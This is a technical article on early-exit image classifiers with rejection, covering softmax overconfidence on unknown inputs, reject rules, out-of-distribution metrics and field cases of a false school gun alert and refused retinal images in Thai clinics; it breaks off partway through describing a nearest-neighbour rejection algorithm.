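# Early-exit image classifiers with rejection: safety when inputs may be unknown

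## How an early-exit classifier answers, and what rejection adds

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "bicycle" or "car". Most current ones are deep neural networks. The picture passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a more abstract description, and a small classifier at the end picks the label. An early-exit network has several of these small classifiers, called branches, at different depths, and any branch may give the final answer and stop the computation. Engineers build networks this way because many pictures are easy to classify, and running every layer on them wastes time and energy.

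A classifier chooses labels from a fixed list, but cameras also capture things that are not on it. A picture of such a thing is an unknown input. For example, a classifier for buses, bicycles and cars has no correct label for a tractor. If it returns "car" and nothing signals that the object was unfamiliar, the result is a silent misclassification. The obvious remedy is rejection, where the classifier gives no label and passes the picture to a person, another system or a safe default. In a network that can stop early, how much rejection helps depends mostly on the confidence score a branch assigns to its own answer.

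### The exit rule

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) presents the rule as an eight-line algorithm. The picture goes through the layers up to branch 1, which computes one raw score per known class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The algorithm then computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is close to zero when one class holds nearly all the probability and largest when the classes share it evenly. If the entropy is below the branch's exit threshold, the network returns the most probable class and stops. Otherwise the picture continues to branch 2, and so on. The last branch has no threshold and always returns its most probable class.

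Other systems use the highest class probability as the confidence instead of entropy. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021), in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, put the early branches on a device near the camera and the remaining layers in a distant data centre. A branch may answer once its highest class probability reaches a target, 0.8 in their experiments. If no branch, including the last, reaches the target, the system uses the label from the most confident branch. The target therefore determines which branch's label the system uses, but the system always gives an answer.

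A large share of answers can come from very shallow branches. In the BranchyNet experiments, a small digit-reading network classified 94.3% of test images at the first of its two exits, which comes after a single layer of the main network. It ran 4.7 to 5.4 times faster than the plain network and lost no accuracy. A much deeper network, tested on ten classes of small colour photographs, classified 41.5% of images at its first branch and 44.7% at its final exit. It ran 1.9 times faster than its plain version, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%. These exits save time, but when the digit reader's first branch makes a mistake, the deeper layers usually never process the image.

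Early exits have since been designed more carefully. In *SQUAD* (2026), a group of branches votes at each exit. The system averages the confidence of the branches that voted for the winning class, then subtracts a margin that is larger when their confidence varies more or when there are fewer of them. It stops only if the result is above the threshold, which is a stricter test than one branch's confidence alone. But if no exit passes the test, the system still has to make a prediction at the last one.

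### Why confidence runs high on unknown objects

Suppose a branch is trained on three classes, including bus but not tractor, and gives a picture raw scores of 6 for bus and 1 for each of the other two classes. Softmax raises *e* to each score (about 403.4, 2.7 and 2.7) and divides each result by the total, so bus receives 403.4/408.9, or about 0.987. The calculation uses only the scores, so if a picture of a tractor produces the same ones, the branch classifies it as a bus with 98.7% confidence.

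Softmax discards the overall level of the scores and keeps only the differences between them. Scores of 1, −4 and −4 give the top class a probability of 0.987, the same as scores of 6, 1 and 1. A picture that fits every class badly can therefore get a high probability if it fits one class less badly than the rest. The closest softmax can get to "none of these" is an even split, which requires all the scores to be equal. Energy scores, one family of detectors for unknown inputs, use the raw scores instead.

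Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier can be highly confident on inputs unlike its training data. Their classifier of handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on pictures of typeset letters, both higher than its mean of 86% on digits it misclassified. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which grows so fast that a small change in the scores changes the probabilities a lot.

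A second cause is the network itself. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces. As an input moves away from the training data in one direction, it eventually stays within a single piece, where the gaps between scores almost always keep growing and the top probability approaches one. Confidence therefore tends to rise with distance from the training data, whereas a safety check needs it to fall. Pixel values have limits, which restrict how far a real image can move in any direction, and Hein and colleagues found a training method that lowers confidence on images far from the training data.

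Raising the confidence threshold helps somewhat, but it doesn't reliably reject unknown inputs. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult described a threshold on softmax output as a way of rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce very uncertain predictions. One of their examples shows why no single threshold works. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark got a softmax score of 0.57, while an ordinary picture from an unknown class that the network classified as a hammerhead got 0.25. A threshold between the two would accept the shark and reject the other picture. But an artificial image that was built to trigger the hammerhead class, and looked nothing like a shark, got 0.98. Any threshold high enough to reject that image would also reject the real shark. Adding an "other" class to the training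 list only moves the boundary between known and unknown inputs, because nobody can collect examples of everything else.

Images of known classes can cause the same problem when conditions change. Pacheco and colleagues trained one set of branches on clean images and another on blurred ones, then tested both at increasing levels of blur. At most levels, the branches trained on blurred images answered more often on the device. At the heaviest blur, the branches trained only on clean images answered more often, and far more of their answers were wrong. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) notes that the best exit threshold depends on the distribution of inputs, so a threshold that suited the test data can become unsuitable in deployment.

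### Rejection, Chow's rule and what to count

Reject options are old and fairly simple to add, yet leading image classifiers still have no built-in way to recognise inputs outside their label list, according to *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of unknown images. The term "reject" can also confuse newcomers, because some papers, such as *EERO* (Valade, Hebiri and Gay, 2024), use it to mean passing an image to the next branch rather than abstaining.

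When should a classifier abstain? C. K. Chow answered this in 1970 with a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the probability that the best label is correct. Answering then costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error, on average, and rejecting costs a fixed amount, for instance the time of the person who looks at the picture instead. So the classifier should reject when

1 − *p* > (cost of rejecting) / (cost of an error).

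If a wrong label is 20 times as bad as a human check, the classifier should reject whenever the chance of error is above 5%. The tractor's confidence of 0.987 gives an apparent 1.3% chance of error, so the classifier labels it. If a wrong label is 100 times as bad as a check, the limit falls to 1%, and the tractor goes to a person, along with every genuine bus whose confidence is below 0.99. This conservative policy rejects inputs when in doubt, including known ones the classifier would have labelled correctly. The penalty for rejection can also vary from input to input, as it does in the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

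Chow's rule is optimal when *p* is the true probability, but a branch has only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another response is to calibrate the estimates, so that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

It is often hard to weigh rejections against errors, for example to say how many minutes of a nurse's time equal one missed diagnosis. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared Chow's model with two that don't require this judgment. Both use coverage, the share of inputs that receive a label, and selective risk, the error rate among those inputs. One maximizes coverage under a ceiling on selective risk, and the other minimizes selective risk with a floor on coverage. The paper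 proves that all three models lead to the same kind of strategy: give the best label unless its expected loss is above a threshold. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. The confidence score therefore doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as it ranks inputs correctly from safest to riskiest and the threshold is chosen to match.

Selective risk and coverage can each mislead when reported alone. A classifier that labels only its single most confident picture may have zero selective risk but be useless. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the chance of a "silent" failure behind an accepted prediction, which is what someone relying on a particular label wants to know. But the result depends on whether the test set includes unknown pictures. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, 900 of known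 classes and 100 of unknown ones. The classifier labels 810 of the known pictures, 16 of them wrongly, and also labels 40 of the unknown ones. Over the known pictures, which are all that a test set without unknowns would contain, selective risk is 16/810, about 2%. Over all the labelled pictures it is 56/850, about 6.6%, because every label on an unknown picture is an error.

### Doubt between classes and doubt about all of them

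The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to reject an input. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs in a region where the model cannot tell the classes apart, such as a distant shape that could be a bus or a lorry. Novelty rejection covers inputs too different from anything in the training data. The survey points out that an ordinary classifier learns only the probability of each label given the picture, not how common such pictures are. It is therefore suited to ambiguity rejection but lacks the information that novelty rejection needs.

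Conformal prediction is a statistical method that tests each label separately, so the labels' scores don't have to sum to one. For each label it computes a p-value, which is small when the picture would be a strange example of that class, and it keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) applies this to two-class problems. Keeping exactly one label counts as an answer, keeping both is an ambiguity rejection, and keeping neither is a novelty rejection. At a level of 0.05, for example, p-values of 0.40 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" keep both labels, while p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 keep neither. If each pair is rescaled to sum to one, as a softmax-style output must, the ambiguous picture becomes 57% cat and the novel one 67% cat, so the picture that resembles neither class gets the higher cat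 score.

How should the two kinds of doubt combine? Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, worked out the best possible rule for a stream that mixes known and unknown inputs. It needs two numbers for each picture *x*. The first, *r*(*x*), is the chance that the label is wrong supposing the picture belongs to a known class. The other, *g*(*x*), is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable this picture is among unknown inputs than among known ones. The optimal rule rejects when

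*r*(*x*) + *w* · *g*(*x*)

is above a threshold. The weight *w* grows with the cost of accepting an unknown input and with the share of known inputs the operator insists on accepting. Take *w* = 0.9 and two pictures that both have a confidence of 0.987, so that *r* is 0.013 for each. If the first looks typical of the known classes, with *g* = 0.02, its score is about 0.03. If the second is five times more probable among unknowns, its score is about 4.5. A rule that relies on confidence alone treats them identically.

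Estimating *g* is difficult because it requires some idea of what the unknown inputs look like. The same paper proves that no learning algorithm that sees only known data can come arbitrarily close to the optimal rule for every possible distribution of unknowns. This is a worst-case theorem, so methods that make assumptions may still work. Nearest-neighbour rejection, for instance, assumes that unknown inputs lie far from stored training examples. A vendor who promises reliable rejection of anything unfamiliar, based on known data alone, is relying on some such assumption. Franc and colleagues propose recording unlabelled pictures where the classifier will be used, which gives a mixture of known and unknown inputs, and estimating *g* by comparing them with the training set.

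A classifier with rejection may wrongly reject a known input, but *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) observes that this does harm only if the classifier would have labelled the input correctly.

### Near unknowns, far unknowns and the two usual measures

Researchers usually call unknown inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source than the training data. The term also covers known classes in new conditions, such as a bus in fog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely known benchmark, distinguishes the two cases, and its ideal system still identifies the bus in fog but rejects images of unknown classes. The benchmark divides these unknown classes into near ones, which are similar in content to the known classes, and far ones.

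Most results are reported as AUROC or FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random unknown input as more unusual than a random known one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. *In or Out?* (2023) defines both measures this way. Other papers, such as the medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), instead treat unknown inputs as the positive class. AUROC is the same either way, but a "false positive" can be either an accepted unknown input or a rejected known one, so readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

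*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports both measures for a recent detector built on CLIP, a model that links pictures to text. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 everyday classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. NINCO contains objects outside the ImageNet classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

| Known classes | Unknown pictures | Kind | AUROC | FPR95 |
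|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | NINCO | near | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | far | 0.967 | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 0.842 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | far | 1.000 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 0.918 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | far | 1.000 | 0.00% |

Telling photographs from handwritten digits is a solved problem, but telling a listed object from a similar unlisted one is still hard. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, about 60% of similar unknown images are also accepted, even though the AUROC is 0.84. This 60% is the FPR95. It is usually more informative than AUROC for safety, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and a deployed system uses only one. However, the 95% level is a convention and wasn't chosen by weighing the consequences of errors in a particular application.

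The digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel averaged 92% confidence on typeset letters, yet its confidence separated them from real digits with an AUROC of 0.85, because it was usually even more confident on the digits. Confidence therefore ranked the two groups fairly well, but it was misleadingly high on letters, so an exit threshold of 0.9 would have let many of them exit classified as digits.

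Part of the gap between near and far unknown classes may be an artefact, because the closer the unknown classes lie to the known ones, the greater the risk that an "unknown" picture in fact shows a known class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reduces this risk by admitting an image only when the evidence points to one clearly identifiable object outside the list of known classes. But there is also good reason to expect a real gap. Bendale and Boult noted that their method, which measures how far the network's internal response lies from the typical response for a class, may fail to reject an unknown type of shark because the response is too similar to that for a known type. Larger models have not removed the problem. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) tested 37 vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, and found that difficulty with unfamiliar concepts was widespread. Models with better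 overall scores did not improve in every category.

The near column probably matters more in practice, because many of the unknown inputs to a working camera are off-target inputs, which are ordinary for the location but which the operator did not train for. A traffic camera will record tractors and mobility scooters far more often than handwritten digits.

### How the branches compound

All of the detection figures above describe one decision per picture. An early-exit network makes several. Let *a*₁ be the share of unknown inputs that branch 1 labels, *a*₂ the share that branch 2 labels among those that reach it, and so on. An unknown input escapes a label only if every branch lets it pass, so the share that ends up with a label is

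1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

If branches 1, 2 and 3 label 5%, 10% and 15% of the unknown inputs that reach them, then out of 1,000 unknown inputs, branch 1 labels 50, branch 2 labels 95 of the remaining 950, and branch 3 labels about 128 of the remaining 855. Together they label about 273, or 27%, even though no branch labels more than 15% of the unknown inputs that reach it.

The shares have to come from the inputs that reach each branch. Branch 1 has already removed the unknown inputs it was most confident about, so those that reach branch 2 are not a random sample. If an engineer tests each branch separately on the full set of unknowns and finds that they accept 5%, 10% and 15%, the total could be anywhere from 15%, if the accepted pictures overlap as much as possible, to 30%, if they don't overlap at all. Valade and colleagues encounter the same issue in their scheme for saving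 computation, where each branch's rate has to be adjusted for what earlier branches have done.

Under the plain exit rule, the last branch labels everything it receives. Its share is 100%, which makes the product zero, so every unknown input gets a known label, however strict the earlier thresholds are. Allowing rejection at the last branch is therefore the smallest change that improves safety, but its effect is limited. If the first two branches label 5% and 10% of the unknown inputs they receive, as in the example, 14.5% of all unknown inputs get a label before the last branch runs, even if that branch rejects every unknown input it receives. To hold the total to 5% over three branches with equal shares, each branch may label only about 1.7% of the unknown inputs that reach it.

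Wrongful rejections of known inputs add up in the same way once each branch can reject. If three branches each reject 5% of the known inputs that reach them, the network can reject up to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of all known inputs. The share is lower when many known inputs leave early with a label, because they never reach the later branches. In a network like the digit reader, where 94% of pictures leave at the first exit, nearly all wrongful rejections would come from branch 1. Most silent misclassifications would also come from branch 1 if unknown inputs left as readily as known ones.

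## Two field cases: a false gun alert at a school and refused images at eye clinics

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, but in a working system the harm from a rejection depends on who receives the picture, how many other pictures are waiting, and what that person can do about it. Two deployed systems show how much the harm can vary. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a camera system mistook a crisp packet for a gun, and police detained four teenagers at gunpoint although officials had already cancelled the alert. In Thailand, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease refused about a fifth of the photographs nurses gave it. Nobody has reported that either system uses an early-exit network, so the cases are not evidence about branches or exit thresholds. They show the harm each kind of error can cause and what can go wrong after a classifier passes a picture to people.

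### From a camera image to armed police

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software called Gun Detect that searches security camera footage for visible firearms. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district introduced the software in 2023 and has had more than 7,000 cameras connected across all the county's schools since spring 2024. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how an alert should be handled. The software estimates how likely a threat is. Omnilert's monitoring staff review any alert that reaches a set threshold and pass it to school security personnel, who decide whether to involve the police.

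On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had been eating crisps, and he told The Baltimore Banner that he put the bag in his pocket when he finished. The software flagged him shortly before 7:04 p.m. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarizes the complaint the four students later filed in court. According to the complaint, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and Omnilert's staff looked at an image before approving the alert. The times below come from the school system, except for the 7:21 dispatch, which comes from the complaint.

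| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 p.m. | Police dispatch officers to the school |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

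At least six police cars came. The students allege that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which draws on body-camera footage, reports that police detained all four but searched only one. None of the students had a gun. A month later, Allen's grandfather told the Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him.

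The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. The superintendent of schools, Myriam Rogers, agreed in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, saying the program had signaled an alert so that people could look, as it was supposed to. This is a fair description of the software. In November 2026, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. An alert from such a system works much like a rejection, because it leaves a reviewer to decide what the object is.

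A policy like that creates a lot of work for reviewers. According to a report by the state inspector general for education, which The Baltimore Banner covered in November 2025, staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, put the county's false positives at 12 a day. If he is right, each of the 7,000 cameras produces a false alert about once every 580 days on average. That rate would look excellent in a trial of one camera, but across the county it amounts to more than 2,000 false alerts in a 180-day school year.

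The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents the inspector general's finding as a false-positive rate of 99%. This slightly overstates the finding, because an alert that needs no police response can still show a real gun, such as one on an officer's belt. But the figure makes it hard to accept the 90% rating as stated. If a rating of 90% usually went with a real threat, alerts with that rating would have to be very rare among the thousands that staff received.

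### Could the system have answered "unknown object"?

Whether Gun Detect can give such an answer isn't public. Omnilert has claimed the software tells guns apart from harmless things such as phones, hand tools and office objects, which suggests its developers trained it on some common non-guns. The claim doesn't cover how the software handles an object that is neither a gun nor one of those.

The crisp packet may not have been an unknown input in the sense used here. If the software only labels images "gun" or "no gun", the correct label was "no gun" and the alert was an ordinary false positive. If it picks from a list of named objects, a crumpled packet half hidden in a hand may have had no correct label, which would make it an everyday off-target input.

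The explanations of the error differ too. An Omnilert spokesperson said the packet looked like a gun because of the lighting on it and other problems with the image. The inspector general's investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the packet itself. In their account, he was holding an unidentified item near his hip, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. If they are right, a better catalogue of snack packaging would probably not have helped, because very little of the object was visible.

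The system would also have needed a rule for handling an "unknown object" answer. A company that considers a missed gun the worst outcome would presumably send an unidentified object at a teenager's hip to a reviewer too. The same people would then have received the same image at 7:04, with a less alarming description. The description might have made some difference to the principal, who opened the image later, but the decisive failures happened after the software had finished.

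### Why the human check did not stop the police

People checked the image twice before the principal acted. Omnilert's staff did the first check and missed the error. The company said the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff verified it and forwarded it within seconds. A reviewer who sees the same poor image as the software, and has only seconds to judge it, can easily make the same mistake.

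In the second check, the three officials recognized the object as a bag of crisps, according to the complaint, and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Under the school system's procedure, safety staff call the police only after they validate an alert, so the cancellation should have ended the matter.

By then, however, the alert had reached 15 people, five in the school system and 10 in the police department. According to the complaint, this happened because the district's settings sent the alert to administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved it. The school system says that administrators outside its safety department receive these messages only for awareness. Most recipients therefore received an alarming picture but had no part in deciding what it showed. The picture went out after the weaker check and before the stronger one, so the cancellation had to reach people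 who already had the picture.

The principal did not notice the cancellation at first. She received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text message, and the investigators noted that someone zooming in on a student's hand on a phone could overlook it. The principal told them she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

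The students give a harsher account in their complaint. They allege that she opened the original alert more than 10 minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the resource officer without acknowledging the cancellation notice. Engel describes this as overriding the cancellation. No court has ruled on these allegations. Who is to blame depends largely on which account is right, but on either account a cancelled alert could still start a police response.

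The uncertainty then disappeared as the case passed from person to person. The alert was for a possible weapon, which three officials ruled out. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The photograph could have corrected that report. Len Kamdang of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, told Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that all the officers had photos of one of the boys holding the bag. The suit alleges that the responding officers failed to review the picture before drawing their guns.

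Kamdang sees the case as one in which people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That fits the end of the sequence better than the middle, when three people used their judgment, quickly reached the right answer and recorded it. The rest of the organization then acted as though they hadn't, and another reviewer would not have fixed that. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, so a late correction is even less likely to work.

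### The inquiry, the lawsuit and the opposite error

The inspector general recommended that the safety department review how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that school executives and police train twice a year. Officials told the investigators that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but they produced no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. That month, police responded to another Omnilert warning at Parkville High School. CBS News reported in *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* that staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no threat.

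The inspector general found no sign of racial bias, a conclusion Allen's family rejects. According to the Banner, the reasoning was that the software analyzes a moving object and doesn't use race or gender. This answers the charge that the software singles out Black students on purpose, but a detector can make more mistakes on images of some people without using race as an input. Determining whether false alerts are equally common for everyone would require comparing error rates between groups.

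On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, they want damages and a court order barring the county from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert apologized for what the students went through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system still uses the software in all its schools, a spokesperson said in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

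Raising the alert threshold would cut false alerts, but Omnilert faces a second lawsuit over the opposite error, a missed gun. In January 2025 its system failed to detect the handgun that a student carried into Antioch High School in Nashville, where he killed another student and then himself. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor is suing Omnilert over its reliability claims. The company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, has said that the weapon was not visible to the cameras. If Fraser is right, no threshold would have helped, because a rejection rule can act only on what the camera records.

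### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

Most of the harm at the Thai eye clinics came from a system that refused images as a precaution. The clinics screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness but responds well to treatment if found early. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google had developed a deep learning system that graded a photograph in minutes, so patients could learn their results during the same visit.

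For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the system in use and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics between November 2018 and August 2019. The system refused any photograph below a quality threshold, so a slightly blurred picture or one with a dark area received no grade, even if the model could have made a strong prediction from it. The developers had set the threshold high to reduce the chance of a wrong assessment. In the first six months, the system refused 393 of the 1,838 images that nurses put through it, or 21%.

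The main reason was the lighting in the clinics. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, and a pupil widens in the dark, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Most of the refused pictures showed retinas, which the system was built to grade, but were taken in worse conditions than it was built for. They resemble the bus in fog more than the tractor. The system did not silently mislabel them, so it behaved correctly by the usual measure of safety.

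Under the study's original protocol, a patient whose image the system refused had to see an ophthalmologist at a hospital on another day. Some had to travel far and take time off work, even though there was no sign that they were ill. Nurses tried a second photograph, which took time and exposed the patient to another flash. One nurse told the researchers that she could read some of the blurry images that the system could not. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the hospital trip to be unnecessary. A patient who doesn't take part gets no immediate result, and the refusal rate doesn't include them.

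The refusal rate per image can also understate how many patients are affected. Suppose each patient has one photograph of each eye and the system refuses 21% of photographs. The share of patients with a refused photograph would be 21% if bad photographs always came in pairs, for example because the room was too bright for both eyes, and 42% if they never did. At a clinic that screens 200 people in a day, that would mean between 42 and 84 hospital referrals for poor photographs, on top of any for signs of disease.

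The system ran on a remote server, and over slow internet connections an upload could take more than a minute. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200. The system's accuracy and rejection rate do not count patients whose images never reached it.

After this first period of use, the team revised the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed refused images together with the patient's medical records, and a refusal no longer led automatically to a hospital visit. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) later reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for specialists who read the same images. Both wrongly flagged slightly under 5% of patients without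 sight-threatening disease. About 31.5% of patients received a referral because of disease, poor vision or ungradable images. In 2024 Google announced that it had licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, who plan six million screenings over 10 years.

The better results don't prove that the original quality threshold was wrong. Some of the 393 refused images would have received a wrong grade, and because the system didn't grade them, the refusal count alone can't show how many. At the clinics, however, a refusal caused much more trouble than retaking a photograph. If the threshold is chosen on the assumption that a refusal only means a retake, the system will refuse too often.

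### What a rejection needs in order to be safe

A rejected picture should go to someone who can make the final decision about it. At Kenwood, 15 people received the alert, but only the safety officials had the authority to validate or cancel it. The other 12 or so could each have acted on it separately. In Thailand, the case first went to a hospital doctor, whom the patient had to travel to see. Under the revised protocol, the picture went to a specialist and the patient didn't have to travel. This was cheaper and required no change to the classifier.

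The recipient also has to answer in time, and a school has far less time than an eye clinic. If a gunman is real, reviewers have minutes to respond, and the Kenwood reviewers needed about two. Retinopathy usually develops over months or years, so a specialist can often take days to review a blurred image without harming the patient. An automatic hospital referral made sense for the few patients at immediate risk but was excessive for most of the others.

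Whether reviewers can keep up depends on volume as well as on the rejection rate. Twelve alerts a day at two minutes each take less than half an hour to review, so the county probably had enough reviewing time, provided someone was on duty in the evening. Dozens of extra hospital appointments from one day's screening are harder to accommodate. A low volume of alerts is also risky when almost all of them are false, because a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking will be right more than 99% of the time but will also cancel the alert for a real gun.

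Finally, the outcome has to reach everyone who received the original message, in a form that replaces it. At Kenwood the cancellation was a separate text, and people could still open and forward the alert. A safer design would update the alert itself, so that anyone who followed the link at 7:17 saw "cancelled" across the image. It would also hold back the wider notification until the safety staff had decided. In Thailand the refusal appeared immediately on the nurse's screen, but it allowed only one response, a referral, even when the nurse had a good reason to choose another.

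A laboratory test of a classifier ends when the picture is rejected, so it shows none of this. After installation, operators have to monitor how long a rejected case waits, how often the recipient resolves it, and how many people act on an alert after someone has cancelled it.

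## A network that can stop early with a label or with a rejection

When the software in the Thai clinics rejected a photograph, it made work for a nurse and a patient, but in an early-exit network a rejection can also save computation, because the network doesn't need to run its remaining layers. In *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty at inference time for early-exit power saving*, Dymond, Stein and Gunn (2023) built a network that can stop at any of four branches with either a label or a rejection. As far as they knew, nobody had put this kind of detection into an early-exit network before. They mainly wanted to save power, but they also mention safety, since a self-driving car might stop suddenly if it mistakes the moon for a traffic light.

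They started from ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image classifier, and added three evenly spaced branches. The classifier at the end of the network is branch 4. They trained all four together on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include ships, trucks, cats and frogs, and the network reached an accuracy of about 95%. The unknown images came from CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs of everyday things), SVHN (house numbers from street scenes) and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). Each test mixed equal numbers of known images and images from one of these collections. The results are averages over five networks trained from different random starts.

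### The distance to the 50th nearest training image

Dymond and colleagues could not base rejection on high entropy alone, although this would have been the simplest design because the plain exit rule already computes entropy. They plotted the entropies of known and unknown images at each branch. Deeper in the network, known images were much more likely than unknown ones to have low entropy, but at higher entropies the two groups overlapped so much that no threshold could separate difficult known images from unknown ones. They therefore added a measurement from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022).

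That method uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes for each picture just before the final classifier. Similar pictures tend to have similar embeddings. Sun and colleagues scale every embedding to length one, store those of the training images, and measure the straight-line distance from a new picture's embedding to each stored one. For CIFAR-10, they keep the 50th smallest distance. A cat might have 50 training images within a distance of 0.3, while a tractor, which resembles few of the training images, might have 50 only within 0.7. Using the 50th smallest distance instead of the smallest prevents one odd training image, such as a truck parked beside a plough, from making a tractor look familiar.

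The method fails without the scaling. On ImageNet, leaving it out raised the share of unknown images accepted at the usual 95% setting by 61 percentage points. Known images tend to have longer embeddings than unknown ones, so without scaling, the embeddings of known images can lie far from each other, which makes those images look unfamiliar.

The method needs no examples of unknown images. An engineer measures the distances of known images and sets the threshold so that, say, 95% of them pass. At this setting, Sun and colleagues accepted an average of 29% of unknown images across five collections with a normally trained network, compared with 58% with softmax confidence. A different training method, which pulls images of the same class closer together, reduced the average to 11%, but the network still accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images because many of them lie close to the training data.

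Dymond and colleagues gave each branch its own distance check. They fitted a bell curve to the distances of known images held back from training, then set the rejection threshold at a chosen percentile of the curve. Suppose the distances at one branch have a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of 0.010. The 99th percentile is then about 0.923, the 95th is 0.916 and the 90th is 0.913. The branch would reject a picture at a distance of 0.920 under the two lower thresholds but not the highest. The check requires no retraining, so an engineer could add it to an existing early-exit network.

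### The algorithm, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the paper combines the two measurements. For each picture it does the following:

1. Run the layers up to the next branch. Keep the embedding and compute the branch's class probabilities.
2. Compute the entropy of those probabilities. If it is below the exit threshold, return the most probable class and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure the distance from the embedding to the 50th nearest training embedding. If it is above the rejection threshold, return −1, the code for a rejection, and stop.
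4. Otherwise, go back to step 1 for the next branch.
5. If all four branches have run and none has labelled or rejected the picture, return the most probable class at branch 4.

At any branch except the last, there are four possible cases:

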